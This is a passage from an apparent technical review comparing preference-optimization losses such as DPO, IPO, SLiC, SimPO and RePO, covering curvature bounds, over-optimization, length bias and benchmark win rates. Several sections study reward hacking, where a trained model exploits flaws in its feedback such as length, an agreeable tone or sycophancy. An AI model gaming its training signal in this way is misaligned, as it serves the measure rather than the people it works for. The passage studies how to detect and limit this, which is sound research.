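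Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They didn't run IPO there, so the evidence for its advantage in this study comes only from Pythia models on summarization. With 256 prompts per checkpoint, they could also have missed a decline of a few points at 6.9B.

### A collapse after 2,000 steps

Agarwal and colleagues found the largest difference. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with either the logistic loss or the squared loss, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare its summaries with those of the starting model. With both losses, the summaries improved at a similar rate at first and peaked in quality at around 2,000 steps. Quality then collapsed with the logistic loss but stayed close to its peak with the squared loss.

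By the end, the margins were very different:

| | Logistic (DPO) | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Target margin | none | 2 nats |
| Average margin in the last batch | 73.2 nats | 4.7 nats |
| Curvature of the loss there, as reported | 0.00066 | 2.0 |

The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses collapsed under the logistic loss but declined only mildly under the squared loss. Agarwal and colleagues also trained models with both losses without a reference model. The probabilities collapsed in the same way under the logistic loss. Training with the squared loss stayed stable but produced slightly worse summaries than it did with a reference model.

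A well-fitted squared loss with a target of 2 would not leave the average margin at 4.7 nats, so that figure may be an average of the margins' absolute values. Either way, many pairs must have been far from the target.

### What curvature can explain

Agarwal and colleagues explain the collapse by the curvature of the loss. Their benchmark is a model π\* whose margin on every pair is the best one for that loss, given how many people prefer each response. For DPO under Bradley–Terry, π\* is the KL-regularized optimum from the first section. Suppose a trained model π has an average loss within ε of the benchmark's, on unlimited data. The theorem, in the form Agarwal and colleagues first published, is

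average KL(π\* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½e^R · Cε/c

Here c is the curvature of the loss, and R is a limit on the size of the margins. C measures coverage. It is the factor by which squared errors in the model's scores can grow in going from the responses in the data to those π\* would write. The divergence is measured from the benchmark to the trained model, so it is large when the trained model rarely writes what the benchmark would write.

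The proof has three steps. First, if the loss is strongly curved, a model with a small excess loss must have margins close to the benchmark's, with an average squared error of at most 2ε/c. Coverage then extends this bound from the data to the benchmark's own responses, but makes it larger by a factor of C. Finally, turning scores into probabilities means exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which introduces the factor e^R.

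The squared loss has constant curvature. The curvature of the logistic loss shrinks roughly as e⁻ᶻ, so c becomes tiny once margins are large. The difference is even greater than in the paper's figures, which give curvature with respect to z, while the theorem uses curvature with respect to h. Multiplying by β² to convert them gives 0.0000066 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO.

With an excess loss of 0.001 and C = 10, the bound is about 1.3 nats for IPO and more than 10³⁴ nats for DPO. These figures use the average margins for R, although the theorem strictly requires a limit on all margins.

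This comparison favours IPO partly because each loss has its own benchmark. The bound limits how far IPO can be from the best model by IPO's standard, but that model may not be good. The theorem assumes that the benchmark fits every pair at once. For the squared loss, this requires preference probabilities to rise linearly with the difference in reward, which Agarwal and colleagues accept is less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

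A deeper problem with using the theorem to explain the collapse is that it applies only to models whose loss on unlimited data is close to the minimum, and a DPO model with margins of 73 nats is unlikely to be one of them. If 80% of people agree on a pair, the lowest possible average logistic loss is 0.50. At h = 73 and β = 0.1, the average is 1.46, because the loss on the minority's labels is very large. The collapsed model had probably overfitted its training labels. If so, its excess loss is large, which is enough to make the bound uninformative.

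Low curvature still matters. When the loss is nearly flat, very different margins give nearly the same training loss, so the data only weakly constrain the margin.

### The same β or the best β

The studies conflict mostly because they held different things fixed. At the same β, IPO regularizes more strongly than DPO, as Tang and colleagues found in their KL measurements at large β and Rafailov and colleagues found on Pythia. But a developer can also regularize DPO more strongly by raising β or stopping earlier. When Tang and colleagues accounted for both options, the advantage of IPO's squared loss disappeared, at least to within the precision of their win rates.

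The collapse in the Agarwal study is harder to interpret because the two losses used different values of β. By the Taylor expansion, DPO at β = 0.1 initially behaves like IPO with a target of 20 nats, ten times IPO's target in the study. DPO would have needed β = 1 to match IPO's initial regularization.

Agarwal and colleagues tried β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for both losses. They used 0.1 for DPO because it gave the best results and 0.5 for IPO because the choice made little difference. This selection is fair to both methods, but the setting with the best results may not be the most stable one. If DPO had reached the same scaled margin at β = 0.5, its margins would have been about 15 nats instead of 73. The best β for DPO was also the lowest value tried, far below the value of about 10 in Tang and colleagues' main experiment.

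IPO has a practical advantage. In the Agarwal study, its results changed little with β, and training for too long did little harm. Tuning DPO to match IPO takes several runs and a reliable judge of the samples. If the judge shares the flaws of the feedback, it may pick a checkpoint from after quality has started to fall.

A newer comparison supports the view that tuning removes most of the difference. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned DPO, IPO and several other methods under the same conditions. For TL;DR, they used Llama 3.2 3B and had GPT-4o judge the results on 500 posts. They also trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on other tasks. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method in the summarization and chat experiments.

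After tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse. Performance depended more on whether a loss compares the two responses with each other, as DPO and IPO do, or scores each one separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not include a hinge loss. They compared the methods at their best settings, so their result is much better evidence of how well each loss can perform than of how it behaves when training runs too long.

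### Why did SLiC behave like DPO?

SLiC has a finite target, so if a target were enough to prevent over-optimization, SLiC should have behaved like IPO on Pythia. It behaved like DPO instead. One reason may be how hard each loss pushes before a pair reaches the target. The table gives the slope as a share of its value at the start of training:

| Loss | z = 0.25 | z = 0.5 | z = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
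| Hinge (SLiC) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic (DPO) | 88% | 76% | 64% |
| Squared (IPO) | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Truncated quadratic | 75% | 50% | 25% |

Rafailov and colleagues used RMSProp, an optimizer that, like Adam, largely cancels the overall size of the gradient, so the effect of each loss depends on how its slope changes during training. IPO's slope shrinks fastest, while SLiC's stays constant until a pair reaches the target margin. At a small β, most pairs may not get that far in one epoch. At β = 0.01, for example, SLiC's target is 100 nats.

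Disagreement between labels leads to the same conclusion. If 73% of people prefer one response and the model can't tell which labels are unusual, the best scaled margin z is 1 for both DPO and SLiC, even though only SLiC of the two has a target. For IPO it is only 0.46. Rafailov and colleagues write all three losses in terms of z and set IPO's target at z = 1. If their code used the original IPO formula, in which the target is 1/(2β), IPO's margins would have been smaller by another factor of two.

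These explanations don't involve IPO's pull-back on margins that overshoot the target. The truncated quadratic loss is flat past the target, so it provides a partial test of whether the pull-back matters. In Tang and colleagues' main experiment, it had about the same best β as the squared loss and a similarly low KL divergence. If the pull-back were essential, the model trained with the truncated quadratic should have drifted further.

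The similarity makes sense when labels conflict. If a pair's margin is well above zero, a similar pair with the opposite label is ranked wrongly by about the same amount, and the truncated quadratic strongly corrects this error. That correction also pulls the first pair's margin back down, which the loss on the first pair does not do. The ceiling on DPO's margin in the ten-epoch Mistral experiment did not pull margins back down either, but it still prevented most of the damage.

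The pull-back could matter more when a model has memorized its labels, or when updates on other pairs push many margins far past the target. The spread of margins in the Agarwal study suggests that IPO was often correcting overshoot. Repeating that run with the truncated quadratic at β = 0.5 would test whether the pull-back matters. If the truncated quadratic holds up as well as IPO, the pull-back is unnecessary.

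Neither a target nor a pull-back stops probability from moving to responses outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a toy task with three possible actions at each step, first on three example sequences and then on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability onto sequences other than those three. This happened at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, though the results varied a lot between runs.

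### Training on fresh samples

If the problem is that the penalty covers only a fixed dataset, one remedy is to keep replacing the data with the model's own responses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* tested this in 2024 with online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC. At each step, the current model writes two responses to a prompt, and a separate preference model estimates the probability p that people would prefer the first. The loss has a term for each of the two possible labels, weighted by p and 1 − p.

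Besides changing the source of the responses, this gives each pair a probability p instead of a single label, so DPO has a finite best margin whenever p is below 1. Two of the arguments for IPO, that a single label looks like a unanimous preference and that the data penalty is not a KL penalty, are therefore much weaker.

Online training affects IPO in a special way. Its h² term now averages over the model's own responses, so its gradient is exactly that of a KL penalty, whereas for DPO the match is only approximate. The preferred solution changes too. Online IPO settles where

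π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y preferred to a response from π) / τ)

The model appears on both sides because it is compared with itself. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player picks a model, is rewarded for winning comparisons and is penalized for KL divergence, so neither player can do better by switching to another model. Online DPO does not generally have this property. Under Bradley–Terry, one of its solutions is the same RLHF optimum as in offline DPO.

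The experiment trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model for 30,000 steps, using news articles as prompts and a 3-billion-parameter preference model trained on TL;DR. The researchers tuned τ over five values from 0.1 to 10, chose the best checkpoint for each method, and repeated the best settings with three random seeds. PaLM 2 compared the summaries. Online IPO beat online DPO and online SLiC 60.8% of the time each, while DPO and SLiC were about even. Results varied by a few points between seeds, so IPO's lead is probably real.

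So fresh samples did not remove IPO's advantage in this study, and neither did tuning. The tuned settings make the result more puzzling. The best τ was 1 for IPO, 5 for DPO and 10 for SLiC, which was the largest value tried. These imply the following best margins for a single pair, in nats:

| Probability that people prefer the first response | IPO | DPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
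| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

IPO and DPO have nearly the same target margins unless the preference model is almost certain. IPO may have won because it doesn't reward near-certainty, where errors in the preference model could do the most harm, or because it was solving a different problem. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right. IPO and DPO behaved alike at small τ, but IPO's win rate fell faster at large τ, so the online losses still need different settings.

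The online versions of DPO and IPO also did much better than the offline versions. The researchers caution that their setup strongly favoured online training, because the starting model could already write good summaries. The preference model also gave the online methods fresh judgments throughout training, which the offline methods didn't get.

Theory suggests some gain from fresh samples whichever loss one uses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound on the error of any offline method, meaning one that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons. The bound depends on how well the model that supplied the responses covers the ideal model's responses. Switching from DPO to IPO therefore can't remove the bound.

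## Does a target margin stop a model from exploiting flaws in the feedback?

In reward hacking, a language model's responses get rising scores from a reward model while their true quality levels off or falls. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* traces the problem to features such as length, an agreeable tone or sycophancy, which correlate with being chosen in the training data but are not what the raters were meant to reward.

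Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is not well defined for methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO and IPO. The closest equivalent is when a model amplifies a feature only because chosen responses tend to have it. This is one possible cause of over-optimization.

A target margin can limit how much a model amplifies such a feature on the training pairs, but the model can still learn the feature and amplify it much more in responses outside the training data.

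### A preference for length, in numbers

Suppose the two responses in every training pair differ by one unit of length, say 50 tokens, and are equally good. The longer one wins 70% of the time. The model can learn only one weight, so its scaled margin z is that weight times the difference in length. The formulas for the best margin then give the weight directly, as the value of z at one unit:

| How often the longer response wins | Difference in length | Logistic (DPO) | Squared (IPO) | Hinge (SLiC) |
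|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 unit | 0.85 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 70% | 5 units | 4.2 | 2 | 5 |
| Always | 1 unit | infinite | 1 | 1 or more |
| Always | 5 units | infinite | 5 | 5 or more |

Although the hinge loss has a target, it amplifies the 70% cue more than DPO does, because it raises any majority preference to the full target margin. IPO's squared loss amplifies the cue least, but DPO with β = 0.21 would produce exactly the same model as IPO with β = 0.1, so for this cue the finite target has no advantage over a larger β.

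The target matters more when the longer response always wins, since DPO then has no finite optimum at any value of β. Cues this reliable occur when one model writes the chosen responses and another writes the rejected ones, because any habit that distinguishes the two models then predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that DPO performed poorly on such data, and that its reward metrics differed substantially from those on data from a pool of models with an external judge. The paper attributes the gap to signals specific to the two generators.

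No training pair differs by five units, so no loss in the table sets a target for that difference. The linear score extends the preference to larger differences. Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's responses to a prompt are one unit longer than the rest. With β = 0.1, the share of these longer responses rises to 5% under the squared loss, 83% under DPO and 96% under the hinge. If they are five units longer, their share exceeds 99.99% under all three. A real model's score may not be linear in length, but nothing in these losses makes it level off.

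Adding pairs with larger length differences would help more than changing the loss. Suppose we add an equal number of pairs that differ in length by five units, and the longer response still wins only 70% of them. The best z at five units falls from 4.2 to 1.0 for DPO, from 2 to 0.46 for the squared loss, and from 5 to 1 for the hinge.

### Which cues get weight

In real data, length correlates with features that people do care about. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse a model whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, apart from a normalizing term. Some features cause people to prefer a response, and others are spurious, meaning they only correlate with the preference.

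Let d be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, m the average of d, and S the average of the matrix ddᵀ. While margins are small, DPO's best change in the weights, w, satisfies

S w = (2/β) m

Applying the same steps to the squared loss gives S w = (1/β) m. IPO therefore learns the same mixture of features at half the weight, so spurious features make up the same share of its margins.

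Moya and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature generically gets some weight in this solution if chosen responses have more of it on average, or if it correlates with a causal feature. Both are properties of the data distribution, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove the weight.

DPO learns to use a cue, such as length, when the cue helps to predict the label beyond what the causal features already predict. This can happen because raters like long answers, or because length stands in for a quality that the model can't detect. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on causal features that the model can represent, then with unlimited data DPO gives length no weight, however closely length tracks accuracy.

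IPO can learn a false cue where DPO wouldn't. In the earlier example with three separators, the pairs had advantages in accuracy and detail of (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Suppose people care only about accuracy, with a reward of 1 per unit, so the first response wins 73%, 88% and 95% of the time. With unlimited labels, DPO's logistic loss recovers the correct weights of 1 for accuracy and 0 for detail. IPO's squared loss gives 0.49 and −0.27, because its targets grow more slowly than the differences in accuracy, so a negative weight on detail improves the fit.

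*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) argues that the weight on a false cue grows throughout DPO training. This is true of a cue that always accompanies the chosen response, but the weight on the 70% cue stops growing at 0.85, where the model's predicted probability matches the 70% rate in the labels.

### Length in real DPO runs

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on TL;DR. Chosen responses were slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens versus 76 in the first dataset and 38 versus 35 in the second. The trained models' responses were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer.

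Length had little or no correlation with the implicit reward on responses from the dataset, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variance in that reward on the models' own responses. Taken at face value, this means that limiting margins in the data would miss most of the problem.

Part of that correlation would arise even if the model had no preference for length, though, because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. When the trained model samples a response, each token is on average more probable under that model than under the reference model, so longer responses tend to have larger log-ratios. At an average gain of 0.1 nats per token, a 50-token response has a log-ratio of 5 nats and a 200-token response has one of 20 nats. The doubling in length is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the regression is.

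Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression on DPO models of three sizes. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1B model than in the 2.8B and 6.9B models. At every size, it explained more when the model had a smaller KL budget. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that models with little capacity or a small KL budget extrapolate more from simple features. If so, a tight target could increase the share of the margin that comes from length, although the total effect of length might still shrink. The regression used the models' own samples, so the same arithmetic may affect its results.

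Park and colleagues reduced the problem by charging a penalty of α per token in the reward. Their loss is

−log σ(z + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

The added term shifts the margin by an amount that varies between pairs. It lowers the required separation when the chosen response is longer and raises it when the chosen response is shorter. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.85 per unit would reduce the learned weight on length to zero.

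With the penalty and a small β, the models wrote responses about as long as those of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5. But their win rates were nearly 20% higher on the helpfulness and harmlessness data and nearly 15% higher on TL;DR, and they had moved further from the reference model. The large β had limited length by limiting everything the model could learn. A target margin has the same drawback, because it limits the total margin rather than just the part that comes from length.

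A target may also take effect too late. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, ordinary DPO's responses became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked in the same period. With the length penalty, the win rate improved throughout two epochs and ended above ordinary DPO's, with less than 40% of its KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the GPT-4 judge's bias toward long answers and then fails to learn subtler features.

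Some of the length bias may come from DPO itself. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimization is inherently sensitive to length, and reports that modifying the likelihood shortened responses by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

Length is only one of the features a model can over-exploit, and correcting for it doesn't remove over-optimization. When Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with the length penalty, win rates still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At low KL divergence, the penalized model did worse than ordinary DPO.

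### Reducing the weight of pairs the model no longer writes

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, try to correct for the growing mismatch between the training responses and the model's own without generating new samples. They multiply each pair's loss by

(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) · (π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

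This importance weight makes an average over the reference model's responses behave like an average over the trained model's. The method caps the weight so that a few pairs can't dominate. (The printed formula takes a maximum where a cap needs a minimum.)

In the first section's worked pair, the chosen response lost 2 nats and the rejected one lost 12. The pair's weight is therefore e⁻¹⁴, or less than one millionth, so it has almost no effect on training. A saturating loss has the same effect once the pair reaches its target, but here the weight is small because both responses became less probable. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average ratio shrank during training and compared the effect to early stopping.

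The main experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B on TL;DR for two epochs, using a larger reward model both to supply the labels and to judge the results. At β = 0.01, DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, and neither a supervised loss nor the length penalty prevented this. The importance-weighted version and χPO avoided the decline. Because the same reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, the decline can't come from a bias in the labels that the judge didn't share. It must come from what the models learned from those labels and how they extended it to new responses.

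A second experiment, on Anthropic's data, shows how much such results depend on the judge. The figures are win rates against the dataset's chosen responses:

| Method | Judged by a reward model | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% |

The length penalty appears to help slightly when one judge scores the results and to hurt a lot when the other does. GPT-4's bias toward long answers may account for some of the difference. All the reported methods build on DPO, so the study doesn't show whether IPO would have needed the importance weights.

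### Planted cues

Researchers can test for exploitation more directly by planting a false cue in the training data and reversing it afterwards. Moya and colleagues did this with invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while irrelevant details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby correlated with quality during training. DPO's ranking accuracy fell sharply when that correlation changed:

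| Training data | Cue as in training | Cue suppressed | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties in the second row are pairs of responses that are nearly equal in quality but differ strongly in irrelevant details. Because the winner is chosen at random, a tie acts under DPO as a pair with a target margin of zero. It restrains only the features on which the two responses differ, unlike a target on ordinary pairs.

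Whether ties help depends on the loss. If we add one tie for each ordinary pair in the length example, with responses that again differ in length by one unit, the longer response wins 60% of all pairs. The best weight then falls from 0.85 to 0.41 under DPO and from 0.4 to 0.2 under the squared loss. It stays at 1 under the hinge, because the hinge's average loss on a tie is the same for every z between −1 and 1, so the tie doesn't pull the margin toward zero.

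Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective Tie Learning* that a few well-chosen ties provide much of the benefit. They trained a model with DPO on ordinary pairs, then picked the ties to which it gave the largest margins in either direction, since these show the strongest reliance on the cue. With 500 ties chosen this way, Llama 3.2 1B reached 92.1% accuracy on a hotel task when tested with the cue reversed, compared with 74.6% for ties picked at random. On a second task, where safe responses usually contained more emojis during training and fewer at test time, the accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%. The method requires changing the cue without changing quality, which is easy for emojis but much harder for sycophancy.

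Planted patterns don't always do this much damage. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, built nine datasets with misleading patterns, such as a date in every correct answer. They trained Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters with the pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The higher share often lowered accuracy, but sometimes had little effect or raised it. DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic problems and worse on most document question-answering tasks.

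None of these experiments included IPO or a hinge loss. There seems to be no published comparison of either with DPO on a planted cue, so the prediction that a target margin limits amplification has not been tested directly. The closest evidence is IPO's milder over-optimization on Pythia, which could have other causes.

### Bounding the reward instead of the margin

Developers who train a separate reward model can intervene when they fit the reward model or when they optimize against it. For Llama 2, Meta intervened when fitting the reward model by subtracting a margin from the reward difference inside the logistic loss, using a larger margin when raters expressed a stronger preference.

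This is a margin shift, so it sets no limit on the reward. It can also increase the weight given to a false cue. In the length example, a constant shift of 1 raises the fitted weight on length from 0.85 to 1.43 per unit. Meta's graded margins would do less harm than a constant shift if raters' strong preferences depended less on length than their weak ones.

A target margin in the reward model's loss would limit reward differences on the training pairs, but not the scores of new responses. Reinforcement learning then searches for high-scoring responses, so it is likely to find some whose scores the reward model extrapolated from the training pairs.

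The alternative is to leave the fitted reward model unchanged and squash its output r during reinforcement learning, for example by training on σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the score of a typical response from the reference model. The squashed reward always lies between 0 and 1, even for responses unlike any in the preference data.

The table applies both approaches to the 70% length cue. It gives the optimal log-ratio of a longer response minus that of a typical one, in nats. The squashed reward uses the logistic fit, with β set to 0.05 so that its effect at one unit equals that of the squared loss:

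| Extra length | Logistic fit, β = 0.1 | Squared fit, β = 0.1 | Squashed reward, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 8.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 units | 42 | 20 | 9.7 |
| 10 units | 85 | 40 | 10 |

The squared loss and the squashed reward give the same results at the lengths in the data. Beyond those lengths, the squared fit adds another 4 nats for each extra unit, while the squashed reward never gives length an advantage of more than 10 nats.

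The squashed reward is close to the one in IPO's theoretical objective. Under Bradley–Terry, σ(r − r₀) is the probability that people prefer a response to the typical one. IPO's theoretical objective maximizes a similar win rate, with the same penalty (τ = 0.05 corresponds to β = 0.1). It bounds the reward of every possible response, whereas the IPO loss applies only to the recorded pairs.

Squashing doesn't correct the reward model's ranking, so longer responses still score higher. It can also make quality matter less. For a typical response, an improvement worth 1 unit of raw reward raises the squashed reward by 0.23. For a response that is five units longer, the same improvement adds only 0.009, because length alone has brought the squashed reward close to its maximum.

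## Do methods with a target margin score better on chat benchmarks?

IPO and SLiC, the older losses with a finite target, usually score below DPO on chat benchmarks. RePO, a newer one, scores above it. These results are weak evidence about the effect of targets, because the methods also differ in how they treat length, whether they use a reference model and how thoroughly researchers tuned them.

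Most of the scores come from two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own. Its length-corrected win rate estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Arena-Hard has 500 mostly technical questions, compares answers with those of an older GPT-4, and doesn't correct for length. All the chat models below have at most nine billion parameters.

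### SimPO against DPO, IPO and SLiC

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, ran the best-known comparison. They started either from base models that they had first fine-tuned on open chat data, or from instruction-tuned models. The base models trained on UltraFeedback. For the instruction-tuned models, they sampled five responses per prompt from the model itself, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. ArmoRM is the stronger of the two reward models they used. The length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

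| Starting model | Source of labels | DPO | IPO | SLiC | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | UltraFeedback | 15.1% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | UltraFeedback | 18.2% | 14.4% | about 12% | 22.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | PairRM | 26.8% | 20.3% | 24.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | PairRM | 40.3% | 35.6% | 26.9% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ArmoRM | 48.2% | 46.8% | 33.9% | 53.7% |

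IPO scores below DPO in every row, but the gap shrinks to 1.4 points with the better labels. The order is less consistent on Arena-Hard, where IPO beat DPO on the Llama 3 base model (17.8% against 15.9%) and was level with SimPO when trained with the ArmoRM labels (36.6% and 36.5%).

SLiC's low scores may have more to do with the scale of its target than with the shape of its loss. The scores are for the original version, which sets a target for the raw gap between the summed log-probabilities of the two responses. The targets tried seem to have been between 0.1 and 2 nats. With such a target, whether a pair contributes to the hinge term depends largely on the lengths of its responses. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter than the rejected one, it may start about 100 nats ahead, so the pair never contributes. If it is 100 tokens longer, the gap may have to grow by about 100 nats before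 the pair stops contributing.

### What the shift contributes

SimPO differs from DPO in averaging log-probabilities over tokens, in having no reference model and in subtracting the shift γ. Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's length normalization and its shift separately, and also added each of them to DPO:

| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
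| DPO with length normalization | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a shift | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO without the shift | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |

On the base model, length normalization alone brings DPO to within half a point of SimPO. On the instruction-tuned model, it lowers DPO's score. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the instruction-tuned model's data, where chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths, whereas the base model's data had a strong length bias. SimPO without its shift still beats length-normalized DPO by nine points on the instruction-tuned model. These two losses differ only in the reference model, so removing it seems to have helped a lot in this case. On the base model, removing the reference model lowered the score by four points.

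Removing the target margin lowered the score by 4.7 points on the base model and 1.2 points on the instruction-tuned one. However, the two models had been tuned with very different margins, equivalent to 0.8 nats per token on the base model and 0.12 on the instruction-tuned one.

Adding a shift to DPO didn't help on either model. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the shift that the reference model already puts into DPO. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) interpret SimPO's γ as a stand-in for a reference model that prefers every chosen response by the same amount per token. Mixing this imaginary reference model with the real one raised the length-corrected score of length-normalized DPO from 44.3% to 47.5% on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

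In SimPO, γ shifts the loss but doesn't limit the margin, so a gain from adding γ isn't evidence that capping the margin helps. If anything, the gain suggests that SimPO separated the preferred and rejected responses too little without γ. As Meng and colleagues raised γ, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. The fall is a reason to limit separation, which either a cap or a smaller γ can do.

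### The pairs that RePO drops

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, apply a hinge to the gap between SimPO's averaged log-probabilities:

max(0, γ − M)

where M is the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's. Pairs with M above γ drop out of the gradient, and all others have equal weight. There is no β, because with a hinge it would only rescale the loss.

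SimPO approaches this rule as β grows. If γ is measured in nats per token, as M is, SimPO gives each pair the weight σ(β(γ − M)). With γ = 0.4, the weights are:

| M, nats per token | SimPO, β = 2 | SimPO, β = 10 | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0 |

SimPO's gradient contains a factor of β, so it grows without limit as β increases instead of converging to RePO's. Dividing the loss by β removes this factor, and Adam has much the same effect.

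With γ = 0.4, the share of pairs above RePO's cutoff, which do not contribute to training, rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400, out of 467 steps. Some of these pairs may never have contributed, because RePO's target limits the raw gap M rather than the distance from the reference model, and the starting model already ranks some pairs correctly by more than γ. The target is also large by IPO's standards. For two responses of 300 tokens each, 0.4 nats per token is a total gap of 120 nats.

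Wu and colleagues also support the hinge with a proof that, over a bounded range, a multiple of max(0, −x) is the tightest convex function lying below the count of wrongly ranked pairs. But this hinge already reaches its minimum at x = 0, where the two responses tie, so the theorem doesn't explain why RePO worked best with γ between 0.4 and 0.6.

The judge is again GPT-4 Turbo, and the figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

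| Starting model | DPO | IPO | SimPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, first set of labels | 40.2% | 35.9% | 43.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 48.2% | 40.6% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20.3% | 22.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 70.4% | 62.6% | 72.4% | 73.6% |

RePO scores 3 to 10 points higher than DPO, but SimPO, which puts no upper limit on the margin, has most of the same lead. RePO scores 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than SimPO. In a separate sweep, SimPO's scores rose as β increased from 1 to 10 and then levelled off near RePO's. At high β, SimPO's logistic loss fades quickly past the target margin, but unlike RePO's loss, it never reaches zero.

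Win rates still depend on the cutoff, γ. They rose and then fell as Wu and colleagues increased γ from 0 to 1. Lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.2 during training worked better than keeping it fixed. They attribute this to underfitting early in training and overfitting later.

### Adding a cutoff to DPO and SimPO

A variant called RePO++ comes closer to isolating the cap. Below γ it has the same slope as SimPO's logistic loss, and above γ it is flat. Wu and colleagues applied both the hinge and this variant to DPO, with the reference model kept in place:

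| Loss | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard | Gemma 2, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma 2, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2% | 35.2% | 70.4% | 58.8% |
| DPO with a hinge | 50.3% | 38.2% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| DPO with a shift and a cutoff | 50.8% | 37.2% | 71.8% | 65.7% |
| SimPO | 55.6% | 33.6% | 72.4% | 57.8% |
| SimPO with a cutoff | 56.1% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |

If the other settings were the same, the last two rows differ only in the cutoff. The cutoff improved all four scores, by 0.5 to 2.3 points. This is the most direct benchmark evidence for a cap, but it comes from two models and the paper gives no error ranges.

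The gains for DPO are larger, up to 6.9 points on Arena-Hard. (The paper's figures of 5% to 12% are relative increases.) The new loss adds both a shift and a cutoff. A shift alone didn't improve DPO in the SimPO experiments, so the gains may come from the cutoff, but having an extra setting to tune may also have contributed.

### A hinge that seldom reached its target

Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, tested hinges on Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, a model small enough that limited capacity is a concern. Their main method, APO-hinge-zero, has a separate target for each response instead of one for the margin. The loss is

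max(0, 1 − r_w) + max(0, 1 + r_l)

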